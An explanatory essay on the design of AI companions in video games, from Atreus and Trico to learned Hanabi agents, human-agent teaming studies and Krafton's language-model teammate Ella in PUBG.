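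Cory Barlog, the creative director of *God of War*, thought Kratos's son Atreus needed to bring something Kratos lacked. One result outside combat, according to Twinfinite, is that Atreus can read the magic runes scattered around the world and Kratos cannot. The camera created another need for him, because it sits just behind Kratos's shoulder and the player often can't see enemies coming from behind. The developers interviewed in Prima Games' *God of War eGuide* mention using Atreus to help keep those enemies away from the player.

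Atreus picks targets, defends himself and breaks free of enemies without much management. The player can also press a button to make him shoot, so when his arrow interrupts an enemy who was about to strike, the player deserves some of the credit for timing the shot. Valve had likewise let the player decide when help was welcome, by having Alyx give hints when the player pressed a key.

A command also lets designers give help a clear drawback. The Valkyries are the hardest enemies in the game, and PlayStation Blog's *How Santa Monica Studio Created God of War's Greatest Challenge* explains two ways to knock one down. Atreus's arrows are the easy way, but they don't stun her long enough for Kratos to land more hits. Throwing Kratos's axe is slower and riskier, but it lets the player do more damage. Nervous players can therefore rely on Atreus and accept a longer fight.

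On the highest difficulty setting, the arrows never knock her down. The designers reduced the ally's help there, as Naughty Dog had with Ellie's rate of fire, but players can discover this change with one arrow. If the arrows had worked one time in four, players would have needed many attempts to find out, and would have lost some of them by trusting Atreus at the wrong moment.

PlayStation Blog describes Atreus's combat as meticulously planned for almost every imaginable situation, including how he interacts physically with Kratos.

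*Don't Leave Me Alone Here* (Barlev, 2021) uses the game as a case study for a theory of rapport between players and companions. The theory takes three components of rapport from social psychology: mutual attention, positive feelings towards each other, and coordination. Barlev argues that games supply these best when the story, the rules and the moment-to-moment play all support the relationship. By this account, the shoot button is part of the father and son's relationship as well as a weapon, because using it well takes coordination. The argument rests on a close reading of one admired game, though, and no one has tested whether players who press the button more feel closer to the boy.

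### An animal that may not listen

Barlev also praises companions who don't bend entirely to the player's will. Trico, in *The Last Guardian* (2016), resists the player's will more than almost any other ally. Fumito Ueda, who had directed *Ico*, reversed that game's roles by making the player the weak one, a small boy lost in ruins. Trico is an enormous feathered mix of bird, dog and cat that can leap between towers and smash the living suits of armour that try to carry the boy away.

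The boy can call to Trico and point to a ledge, but Trico may stare at him, scratch or wander off before obeying. Ueda intended this. A creature that obeyed at the press of a button would feel like a vehicle, and players would have no reason to wonder what it was thinking.

Critics were divided over Trico, sometimes within a single review. Many thought it the most convincing animal a game had ever shown, but many also complained about having to stand on its back and repeat a command while the camera swung into its feathers.

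The delay does particular harm in puzzles, because the player can't tell whether a command is wrong or Trico is just slow to obey it. In a hypothetical puzzle, the way forward leads across one of two ledges, and the player has no idea which. Trico obeys a correct command 60% of the time and never jumps to the wrong ledge. The player points to the left ledge and Trico does nothing. If Trico were perfectly obedient, the player would now know that the right ledge was correct. Instead, the left ledge still has a 29% chance of being correct, which falls to 14% after a second refusal.

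| | Obedient ally | Trico, obeying 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the left ledge is correct, before any command | 50% | 50% |
| After one refusal | 0% | 29% |
| After two refusals | 0% | 14% |

So the player has to choose between pestering Trico, who may be right to refuse, and abandoning a solution that may have been correct, and neither feels much like friendship. If Trico visibly showed that it had understood the command, the player could tell stubbornness from a mistake, which would remove most of this doubt without making Trico more obedient.

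Still, because Trico sometimes disobeys, the player has some reason to feel that it chose to jump when it finally does. The *Wildlands* squad can't create that feeling, because it always carries out a Magic Shot when ordered.

### Three hits to kill

Naughty Dog's stealth fix stopped Ellie from giving players away, but it became one of the first game's best-known flaws. GamingBolt's *The Last of Us Part 2's Friendly and Enemy AI* (2019) calls the AI the fault that people still brought up most often, particularly allies running around in front of guards who didn't notice them. GamesRadar+'s *The Last of Us 2 allies will be a lot more useful* reports that Anthony Newman, the sequel's co-director, told GameSpot that players had often criticised the allies.

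Emilia Schatz, a lead designer, partly blamed the PlayStation 3, which she said had too few resources to let allies sneak properly. The studio began work on the problem with the hero's brother Sam in *Uncharted 4*, and she promised that allies in *Part II* would stay hidden and keep out of the way much better. It made sense to improve the sneaking first, because an ally who sneaks badly needs to be invisible to guards. As the ally's sneaking improves, this invisibility matters less and the studio can begin to remove it.

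Newman gave gunfire as an example, saying that the studio had dropped the "fake damage" of its earlier allies and that in *Part II* an ally's hit would count exactly as much as the player's.

For example, an enemy might need three hits to die. Dina, Ellie's girlfriend and ally, hits him twice, while Ellie is behind a car with two bullets left. In the fake version, each of Dina's hits does a fifth of the damage of one of Ellie's, a figure invented for this example.

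| | Equal damage | Fake damage |
|---|---|---|
| Damage Dina has done, counted in Ellie's hits | 2 | 0.4 |
| Hits Ellie still needs | 1 | 3 |
| If Ellie leaves cover and hits with both bullets | He dies on the first, and she has one left | He survives, and she has none left |

Leaving cover is a good plan under the equal rule, but it could kill Ellie under the fake rule. Dina's help misled the player about how many hits the enemy needed. If Ellie had been alone, the player would have known that the enemy needed three hits and would have stayed behind the car. In that moment, Dina's help was worth 0.4 of a hit and did considerably more harm than good.

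A player who has worked out that Dina's bullets do little damage can plan safely under either rule by ignoring her. That is a poor outcome for a studio that wants players to value her. Noticing the weak damage takes some effort, though, because the enemy may stagger convincingly whether the bullet did full damage or a fifth of it.

With equal damage, players don't have to work out what Dina's bullets do, because they already know what their own do. This also brings perceived help closer to actual help, at least for gunfire, since a player who finishes off an enemy with one shot after Dina has hit it twice can see exactly how much she contributed.

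Newman gave a similar reason for changing the enemies. Palumbo reports that the sequel's guards have an extra state that the studio sometimes called "vague knowledge", in which they suspect that someone is nearby but don't know where. Newman wanted these guards to behave realistically so that players could predict their actions from everyday knowledge of how people behave.

### What Naughty Dog kept adjusting

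Newman made his promise about nine months before release. He spoke of "every time you see your ally shoot an enemy", which doesn't cover shots the player doesn't see. In the first game, Ellie had fired at nobody when she was off screen. Newman also credited "clever AI tricks" without saying what they were.

The finished game lets players make some of the adjustment themselves. PlayStation's *Accessibility options for The Last of Us Part II* lists a separate difficulty setting for allies, with five levels that change how aggressive they are in combat and how often they kill enemies. GameSpot's guide to the same menu labels the two ends of the scale "Aggressive" and "Passive".

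This is possible even if an ally's bullets do full damage. If Dina fires every two seconds and hits 30% of the time, she kills a three-hit enemy about every 20 seconds. If the game lowers her accuracy to 10%, she takes a minute. Each hit still does full damage, and a player can still count the hits. The menu doesn't show whether the game changes her accuracy, her rate of fire or how often she leaves cover, but any of the three would have this effect.

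The player can therefore plan around the hits Dina has already landed, but knows much less about the hits she is going to land. Newman's example concerned only the hits already landed. Knowing about those is enough for a player deciding whether to take the last shot, but it is of little use in deciding whether to run across a street and trust her to deal with the man at the window.

Enemies can also still grab allies, but with an option called "Allies don't get grabbed" turned on, allies escape automatically except in certain fights. Another option makes the player's own character invisible to enemies while lying down, either for a limited time or indefinitely. Naughty Dog had once given Ellie a form of this protection without telling anyone. Now players could turn it on themselves, in a menu that warns how much it can alter the game, which makes the staged help look much less like deception.

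The studio gave its own account of the allies a year later in a Game Developers Conference talk, *Bringing Allies to Life in the 'Last of Us Part II'* (Collinsworth, Einhorn and Mach, 2021). The talk aimed to show how the team pushed allies' performances, behaviour and combat to "new levels of realism". Its published summary refers to Ellie and Joel's visit to an abandoned museum and to fights alongside Dina, but it does not mention bullet damage or what guards can see, so the claim of equal damage relies on Newman's interview.

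Gematsu's *The Last of Us Part II* (2020) quotes the studio promising, just before release, allies who would help the player find the way, spot enemies and "meaningfully help you in combat encounters". Players argued mostly about the game's story, so it is hard to find out what they thought of the allies. One reviewer, at The Outerhaven, enjoyed the fights but felt as if "an unseen director" were making sure that things happened at dramatic moments. That is only an impression, but it suggests that a player can feel somebody is arranging the battle even when every bullet follows the game's rules.

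### Reliable help and fair help

It is tempting to treat *Wildlands* as the game that chose comfort and *Part II* as the one that chose trust. But a player can rely on a Magic Shot more completely than on anything Dina does. Whether an ally follows the player's rules and whether the player can predict the ally are separate questions, and the allies of these years answer them in nearly every combination:

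| What the ally does | Does it follow the player's rules? | Can the player predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A *Wildlands* squadmate takes a sync shot | No | Yes, once he accepts the target |
| The same squadmate joins a gunfight | No, his strength changes with the player's performance | Only roughly |
| Atreus shoots a Valkyrie on command | No, he has his own abilities | Yes, after one try on each difficulty |
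| Trico hears a command | No, it behaves like an animal | Only roughly |
| An ally with fake damage hits an enemy | No | Only if the player has worked out the discount |
| Dina hits an enemy in view | Yes, according to Newman | Yes |

The case for guaranteed success is that an ally's failure can ruin the player's work. *Game Developer*'s writer says of the squad that "we have a low tolerance for their failure", and the volleys of three show why. One miss can undo a long, careful approach, and the player could have done nothing to prevent it. A player whose attack has just failed because Midas missed by an inch is unlikely to care that the simulation was fair.

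The guarantee also works because squadmates tell the player when they can't make a shot. If one can't hit the man in the bunker, he says so before anyone fires, and the player can make another plan. Trico, by contrast, refuses without explanation. Fake damage also fails without explanation, and the player finds out when an enemy who should be dead shoots back.

Guaranteed success gives players a poor sense of what an ally can do. After fifty perfect sync shots, a player will probably believe that Weaver is a brilliant marksman. This is harmless while the player keeps ordering sync shots, because the belief predicts the right result, though for the wrong reason. It becomes a problem when the player leaves Weaver to hold one side of a village in an open gunfight. His shots there follow different rules and may be getting weaker because the player is losing, which the player could not have learned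 from the sync shots.

Consistent rules hold up better in new situations. A player who has learned how many hits an armoured enemy takes can apply that to Dina's hits in the next fight, or to another ally's hits on a different street. An ally's success is also some evidence of skill if the ally could have failed, so Dina can earn the player's trust in a way that an ally using a Magic Shot can't, however well placed the shot is.

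Allies that follow fair rules are harder to build, however. Naughty Dog needed fights in carefully designed spaces, a newer console, and years of work on sneaking before it could loosen Ellie's old protections, and it still kept a setting to control how often allies kill. Ubisoft had a map the size of a small country, where players might arrive by parachute, so a squad that followed fair rules would have failed in ways no tester had seen.

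Neither studio published a comparison that could show which approach players prefer or which helps them more. Researchers could easily test part of this by building one fight with both damage rules, pausing it after the ally has landed two hits, and asking players how many more shots it will take to defeat the enemy. Under the fake rule, players who keep answering "one" are making plans that will fail, while those who answer "three" have stopped counting on the ally.

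## Allies that plan, adapt or learn, 2011 to 2026

The rules behind Ellie, Dina and the *Wildlands* squad suit an average player and make at most a simple adjustment for how a fight is going. Since 2011, researchers have tried to build adaptive allies, which change their behaviour based on what they infer about the individual player. Some of these allies work out the player's goal and plan around it, while others switch tactics as the player gets into or out of trouble. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a very large number of games and learns to favour the moves that earn the most reward.

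Many learned allies stop adapting once training ends. Their habits are then as fixed as a scripted ally's, and they play the same way with everyone. Whether people like them depends heavily on whether those habits make sense to a person.

### Planning around the player's goal

CAPIR, a system from 2011, divides a game into smaller tasks and calculates how a pair should play each one. During the game, it compares the player's moves with what someone doing each task would probably do, and the ally helps accordingly.

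Suppose the player is heading for either a gate or a generator, and the ally initially treats the two as equally likely. Players step left 80% of the time when they want the gate and 30% of the time when they want the generator. A single step left therefore raises the ally's estimate that the player wants the gate from 50% to about 73%, because 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

POMCoP, from 2012, also takes its own uncertainty into account when planning, so its ally can ask a question or wait for more evidence. Suppose the ally earns 10 points for helping with the right task and none for helping with the wrong one. Asking always gets a true answer but subtracts 1 point for the time and annoyance.

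| Steps left so far | Chance the player wants the gate | Value of going to the gate now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The ally should ask at any point before the third step, after which it knows enough to act. If the player hates interruptions and a question loses 3 points, asking is worth only 7, and the ally should act after one step. Navi's designers faced the same trade-off but had no estimate of what the player was trying to do.

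The method depends on a complete list of the player's possible goals. If the list leaves out looking at the view, a player who wanders left to do so moves just like one who wants the gate, and by the third step the ally wrongly assigns the gate a 95% probability. Designers can list every task in a small maze, but would struggle to do so for a map like that of *Wildlands*.

### Reacting to how the player is doing

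An ally can also adapt without knowing the player's goal. In 2013 Tremblay and Clark Verbrugge proposed a companion for first-person shooters that adjusts its behaviour to the player's experience of the fight. It might hang back while the player is comfortable and attack harder once the player is losing health quickly. The *Wildlands* squad does roughly the reverse, fighting better when the player is doing well. Designers therefore still have to decide how an ally should respond, even when the game judges the player's state correctly.

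Estimating the player's sense of danger correctly is also difficult. Tremblay compared three ways to calculate danger in stealth games with people's judgements of which path was safest. A calculation based on distance from enemies agreed with people on 10 of 15 levels, one based on near misses on 9, and one based on exposure to enemies' view on 8. An ally relying on any one of them would misjudge the player's sense of danger on at least a third of the levels.

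*A Framework for Complementary Companion Character Behavior in Video Games* (2018) proposes a companion that adapts its actions to the player's behaviour without scripts or advance training. Developers still set the probabilities behind its decisions, which gives them some control over how it behaves in their game.

### How self-play creates private habits

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people have time to play, so researchers often have a program practise with copies of itself. This method, called self-play, has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go. In cooperative games, however, two copies can also raise their score by developing codes that nobody else knows.

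Most of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card earns a token back. The game ends early if the team plays three wrong cards.

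Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. Among people, a hint about a card the partner has just drawn often means "play this now". Some learned agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". Suppose such an agent points out a person's only red card, a 4, when the red pile has reached 1. Another copy of the agent would discard its fifth card, but the person takes the hint as a signal to play the red 4, which uses up one of the team's three mistakes.

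Self-play doesn't favour a code's human meaning over a private one, because both work equally well between copies of the same agent. Suppose a team relies on five codes, each equally likely to take on either of two meanings. Copies of the same agent agree on all five, but two agents from separate training runs do so only one time in 32.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learned agents from separate training runs and found that they scored barely above zero. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for this and later agents:

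| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With agents it did not train with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

These scores come from tests under different conditions, so small differences mean little. But SAD+AUX's drop from 21.1 with unfamiliar agents to 9.2 with people is large. Other-Play's training discourages arbitrary codes, such as giving red a meaning that blue could just as well have had. It did much better with people than SAD+AUX did, though only a few people took part. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, and 15 for the best rule-based agents playing with people.

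### Practising with many partners

One remedy is to train the agent with more varied partners. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents (2019) learned a team shooter by playing with and against a population of agents. They won more often than strong human players, and people who played with them rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. Private codes also matter less in a game like this, because a teammate who runs to defend the base is useful even if no one has agreed on what that move means.

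Fictitious co-play (2021) trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and saved versions of them from earlier in training, so its partners range from clumsy to skilled. Siu, Peña and colleagues note in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) that the method worked well with people in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. They later tested a similarly trained agent, Any-Play, in Hanabi, where people gave it low ratings.

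The choice of training partners matters as well as their number. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained learning agents with rule-based partners modelled on human play. Most agents learned to play well only with their training partners, but training with one of the partners led to a far more general style.

### High scores with a disliked partner

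In 2021 Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. The players didn't know which partner was which. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand.

With only 29 players and widely varying scores, a real difference in how much the two agents helped could have gone undetected. Individual results show the split between score and preference more clearly. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play and still gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot:

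| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

Scores generally rose in the second set of games, as people got used to playing. But practice can't explain these results for participants 6 and 20, because they played with Other-Play first.

MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* overstates its result when it reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, Other-Play. Novices rated the two partners similarly, and most of the gap in ratings came from the 19 more experienced players, who rated Other-Play much lower than novices did. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard to do with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. One participant complained, "I gave him information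 and he just throws it away." Some players reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up trying to work with it.

This experiment compared only one script with one learned agent, so it doesn't show that players generally prefer scripts. SmartBot's rules also included human conventions, and players may have liked those conventions without caring whether they were scripted or learned.

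### Eight partners and 241 players

In 2025 Siu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and then four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. There were eight agents:

- RandomBot, which picks any legal move
- SmartBot and HolmesBot, which follow hand-written rules
- Other-Play and Any-Play, which learned with methods meant to prepare them for unfamiliar partners
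- three versions of Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning is designed to prevent private codes from forming. Its first version bases its play on the facts of the game and doesn't read hidden messages into its partner's moves. If its partner tells it that a card is red, it infers only that the card is red. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. The experiment used the first, second and fourth versions.

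Players rated the Off-Belief agents among the highest, above the rule-based agents, so a learned partner can please players more than a scripted one. Other-Play's ratings were again low, about level with SmartBot's. Before the experiment, Other-Play and Any-Play had been the best of the eight at playing with other kinds of agents, averaging just over 16 points, against 12.5 to 14.8 for the Off-Belief agents. With people, the Off-Belief agents scored higher than either.

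The researchers added up each player's answers to six questions about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability. They then correlated this rating with measures of the agents' play:

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score the person and agent achieved together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with other kinds of agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
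| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows it could play | 0.42 | 0.17 |

With a correlation of 0.20, the team's score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, even though players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score.

The other correlations are less informative than they look because, apart from RandomBot, there were only seven agents, and three of them were versions of Off-Belief Learning. Those three had the most varied moves of the seven, so if players liked them for any reason, variety would correlate with high ratings. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures overlap and that they couldn't reliably separate the effects.

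### Moves that look senseless

The last two measures in that table concern what game theorists call dominated and dominant moves. A dominated move leaves the team worse off than another available move, whatever the other players do. Siu and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, reasonably assuming that a person notices consequences that far ahead.

Suppose the red pile has reached 2 and the blue pile has reached 4. The agent has learned from hints that it holds the red 3 and a blue 2.

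| Move | Immediate result |
|---|---|
| Play the red 3 | The team scores a point |
| Discard the red 3 | The team gets a hint token back but loses a card it could have scored with |
| Play the blue 2 | The team uses up one of its three mistakes |
| Discard the blue 2 | The team gets a hint token back and loses nothing |

Discarding the red 3 and playing the blue 2 are both dominated moves. The pack has only two red 3s, so if the other is already gone, discarding this one stops the red pile at 2 and lowers the best possible score from 25 to 22.

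Siu and colleagues estimate that, excluding RandomBot, an agent's rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each additional 1% of its turns that it spends discarding a card it knows it could play. But none of the seven agents did this on more than 0.5% of its turns in games with other agents, so the estimated drop across the observed range is about 4.5 points.

Players could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had known the card was wrong in 43% of cases. When they pressed it after a discard, the agent had known the card was playable in only 13% of cases, so most of the discards that bothered people were not dominated by this definition. Some may have been like the ignored hint, where a person thinks they have clearly told their partner to play a card but the partner has interpreted the hint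 differently.

### Human, rule-based and learned partners compared

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) added a human partner to the comparison. To test two new questionnaires, 94 students played two Hanabi games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The students rated each partner from 1 to 6.

| Average rating | Human | Rule-based | Learned |
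|---|---|---|---|
| How cooperative the partner seemed | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The player's own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rule-based agent came close to the human, and the learned agent was far behind both. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and Canaan and colleagues had already found that agents trained this way usually play badly with anyone else. Its poor result is therefore consistent with the good ratings for Off-Belief Learning.

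After the games but before giving their ratings, the players learned whether each partner was human or artificial. As the label experiments showed, this alone could have lowered the ratings of both programs. It can't easily explain the gap between their ratings, since players knew both were artificial.

Players rated their own contribution almost the same with all three partners, so they seem to have blamed the learned agent for the poor teamwork. They may have been right, but people in earlier experiments misremembered how much they themselves had helped. Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies compare their questionnaire results with task performance and error rates.

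### Winning without satisfaction

Unlike Hanabi players, who have the same powers, partners in hand-and-brain chess do different jobs. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move for a piece of that type. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players teamed up with an AI and chose their role before every move.

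They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, but their average satisfaction with the AI was 2.72 on a scale from 0 to 6, slightly below the midpoint. Trust averaged 3.0 and the sense of team cohesion averaged 2.4. Winners gave higher ratings on average, but with so few people, only the difference in cohesion was statistically significant.

Each opponent was a program rated close to the player, so an evenly matched player might expect about half the points. The teams scored 71%, counting draws as half. The AI may well have helped, but no one played the same opponent without it, and every team had the advantage of playing white.

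The AI always played like an intermediate club player, while the participants ranged from beginners to advanced players, so it could look brilliant to one and foolish to another. Its engine, Maia, imitates human moves, including mistakes, but the participants knew only that their partner was an AI. Some couldn't reconcile its good moves with its bad ones. One became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose, and another suspected that it could make good decisions but sometimes chose not to. Evidently, an ally that imitates people can still confuse players who expect a computer to play consistently.

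In the interviews, many participants described being the brain as a way to keep control. A player who names the queen at least knows which piece is at risk. After a move that "lost me my knight", one participant began choosing this role to limit the damage the AI could do. Others preferred to be the hand when there were too many options, because the AI's choice narrowed them down. One player grew more confident during the game because the AI's decisions fitted their own plans.

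Choosing a role gave players some control but didn't reliably improve their play. On turns when they switched roles, a strong chess program rated the resulting moves lower. Players may have switched in positions they already found difficult, so switching didn't necessarily cause the worse moves.

### Rewarding an ally for human gain

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to help players achieve their own goals in *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most popular answer, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, which rates a player's individual performance. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have more highlights, such as defeating several opponents in quick succession.

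The simplest approach is to reward the agent whenever the player does well. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the agent learned to follow the player around for the whole game, which badly reduced the team's chance of winning. They attribute this to how the approach assigns credit. If a player defeats two opponents unaided, an agent standing nearby is still rewarded, so it learns to stay close to the player.

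Their solution was to subtract what the player would have achieved anyway. They call the remainder human gain:

Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s)

Here s is the current situation and a is an action the agent might take. G is the total reward the player then earns towards their own goals, with later rewards counting slightly less, and E[G | s, a] is its expected value if the agent takes that action. V₀(s) is the expected value of G from the same situation with the original agent, which had trained only to win.

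Suppose the player and the agent are both near a monster that gives a bonus to whoever defeats it. With the original agent, the player could expect a reward of 5. Training compares each action's gain with the average positive gain, which is 3 in this invented example. It then doubles the result and adds the action's advantage for winning the match.

| Agent's action | Player's expected reward | Human gain | Gain minus 3 | Advantage for winning | Total |
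|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the monster | 4 | −1 | −4 | +1 | −7 |
| Leave it to the player | 7 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Leave it and protect the player | 9 | +4 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Training makes the third action more likely and the other two less likely, even though taking the monster is best for winning.

Human gain compares the new agent with the old one, not with having no ally, so it doesn't measure whether the agent actually helps. If the player in this example could have expected 8 points without any ally nearby, an agent that only leaves the monster alone has a gain of +2, but the player is still a point worse off than with no ally. In a five-player team game, the comparison with having no allies is also hard to define, because a team with four empty places would be certain to lose.

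The new agent also builds a summary of each player's recent play and uses it to choose its actions, so it is both learned and adaptive. Half of its training games involved only agents, to preserve its skill. In the other half, it practised with a program that imitates strong human players.

The 30 players then played 20 matches each, without knowing which agents they had as teammates:

| | Top 1% of players, original agent | Top 1% of players, new agent | Top 30% of players, original agent | Top 30% of players, new agent |
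|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in team fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

Players won less often with the new agent but rated it higher overall and for the experience of playing. One player said it "frequently helps me do what I want to do". The gains in MVP score and highlights are unsurprising because the training rewarded them directly. The ratings are better evidence because the agent never trained on players' opinions.

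The drop in win rate is less certain. If each player split the 20 matches evenly between the agents, each percentage is based on 150 matches, and the stronger group won 8 fewer matches with the new agent and the weaker group 6 fewer. Chance could produce differences of that size. However, the win rate also fell slightly when each agent played 10,000 matches with the simulated player, so the new agent probably does lower it.

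Whether a better MVP score is worth losing some matches depends on what the player wants. Someone trying to climb the rankings might reasonably object. Gao and colleagues also tested a version that helps the player stand out while the team is in a good position and otherwise concentrates on winning. The threshold for switching can be adjusted for players who care more about one or the other.

### What separates liked partners from disliked ones

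In all these games, players liked partners whose actions they could interpret. Siu and colleagues distinguish legibility, which means making one's intentions clear, from predictability, which means doing what others expect. A *Wildlands* squadmate who says he can't take a shot may surprise the player, but he is still legible. Legibility is essential in Hanabi, because a player who doesn't know why a partner gave a hint can't use it properly.

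The 2025 ratings make legibility look slightly more important than it is. Two of the six questions asked whether the player understood the agent's intentions and found it predictable, so an agent scored higher just for being legible. In 2021, though, people also favoured SmartBot when asked simply which partner they preferred.

Avoiding moves that look irrational is harder to justify, because a strange move may be a good one. In a 2016 Go match, commentators at first thought the AlphaGo program's 37th move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. An ally that avoided such moves to look sensible would give up actual help for perceived help. But a partner's reaction also affects the result. Suppose a strange discard would raise the team's expected score by 1 point if the person took it calmly. If the person instead stops giving useful hints and the team loses 3 points as a result, an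 ordinary-looking move would have been better for both the score and the relationship.

Players also want something worthwhile to do. Hanabi is a poor test of this because its rules guarantee each player half the turns. *Honor of Kings* has no such rule, and the agent people preferred sometimes left a monster it could have taken. In the chess experiment, players chose their role every turn, but many still worried about how much they were leaving to their partner. Giving the player a job may not be enough if the ally can ruin the player's work a moment later.

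Siu and colleagues suggest that developers could train an ally to avoid moves that look irrational or have it explain such moves beforehand. The rules of Hanabi forbid such explanations, and the chess players' partner could communicate only through the pieces it chose.

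## Allies that talk, 2025 to 2026

An ally that talks could explain a strange move, which the learned partners in Hanabi could not do, and could take orders too complicated for a button. A language-model ally understands and produces speech or text using a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

The most detailed public account of a talking ally is about Ella, a character in *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooter from the South Korean company Krafton. Teams land on a map without weapons, scavenge for equipment and fight until one team remains. From 17 June to 1 July 2026, a test mode called Ally Duo paired each player with Ella. Krafton calls the technology PUBG Ally. Its research lead, Hyunseung Kim, and project manager, Yujeong Son, explained how it works in an interview with NVIDIA, the chip company that supplied some of the models.

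### From a spoken order to an action

Suppose the player asks, "Can you cover me while I cross?" A speech recognition program turns the question into text and passes it to the language model. The model works only with text, so it looks up the facts it needs through what Krafton calls observation tools. These cover Ella's condition, her teammate, nearby items and the state of the fighting. Each returns a short description from the game's data, such as which rifle she is holding and how many bullets are in it. The model then writes a reply and chooses an action, and a third program speaks the reply aloud.

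A behaviour tree carries out the action. It also handles aiming, movement and returning fire by itself, so Ella can shoot back without waiting for the language model. An event in the game can also start the process, which lets her speak first.

Every step takes time and can go wrong. With invented delays, the exchange might look like this:

| Step | Delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The game waits to be sure the player has finished speaking | 0.4 seconds | It cuts off the end of the order |
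| Speech recognition writes down the words | 0.2 seconds | It mishears a word over the gunfire |
| The model checks the game and decides | 0.7 seconds | It checks the wrong thing or misunderstands the request |
| The reply starts to play | 0.2 seconds | Ella promises something that she then doesn't do |

Ella starts to answer a second and a half after the player stops talking. An enemy running at six metres a second covers nine metres in that time, so a callout like "He's behind the truck" may already be false. Errors also compound across the four steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exchange succeeds only about 81% of the time.

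Players use slang, abbreviations and their own names for places, which makes them harder for an AI ally to understand. Krafton studied how *PUBG* communities talk in English, Korean and Chinese, and had language experts review the results.

### Fitting Ella onto the player's computer

Krafton also tested language models on remote servers, but network delays and processing time often made the replies too slow. It instead chose a small model that runs on the player's graphics card. The model has 2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they would fill about 4 gigabytes, half the memory of the smallest card the mode accepts, and *PUBG*'s graphics already use much of the card's memory. Krafton therefore stored the parameters less precisely. At half a byte each, for example, they would take up only 1 gigabyte.

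The model also saves time by reusing calculations. Krafton keeps the model's standing instructions as similar as possible from one turn to the next and updates only the most relevant facts about the match. If the first 1,400 words of a 1,500-word prompt haven't changed, the model only needs to process the last 100.

Giving a spoken order is still slower than pressing the button that makes Atreus shoot. An order to Ella takes a second or two to say, and then she has to interpret it. That delay makes speech a poor way to tell an ally to shoot the man in the doorway. Speech works well for asking her to look out for a particular rifle or drive to the far side of the river, since few games have a button for every such request.

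### Keeping her to the facts

A language model can produce a confident sentence about a match without checking whether it is true. Krafton limited this risk by restricting Ella to one map, Sanhok, and one mode. It also sorted items into those she can use, those she can only recognise, and those that don't exist there.

The developers then gave a larger model a precise description of this world and had it write examples of good replies, including cases that called for looking something up in a dictionary of weapons and rules. They trained the small model to imitate the larger one, a process called distillation. The training also taught it to check the game again instead of relying on what it had seen earlier in the match. According to Kim and Son, Ella's factual claims therefore trace back to values she has just fetched from the game.

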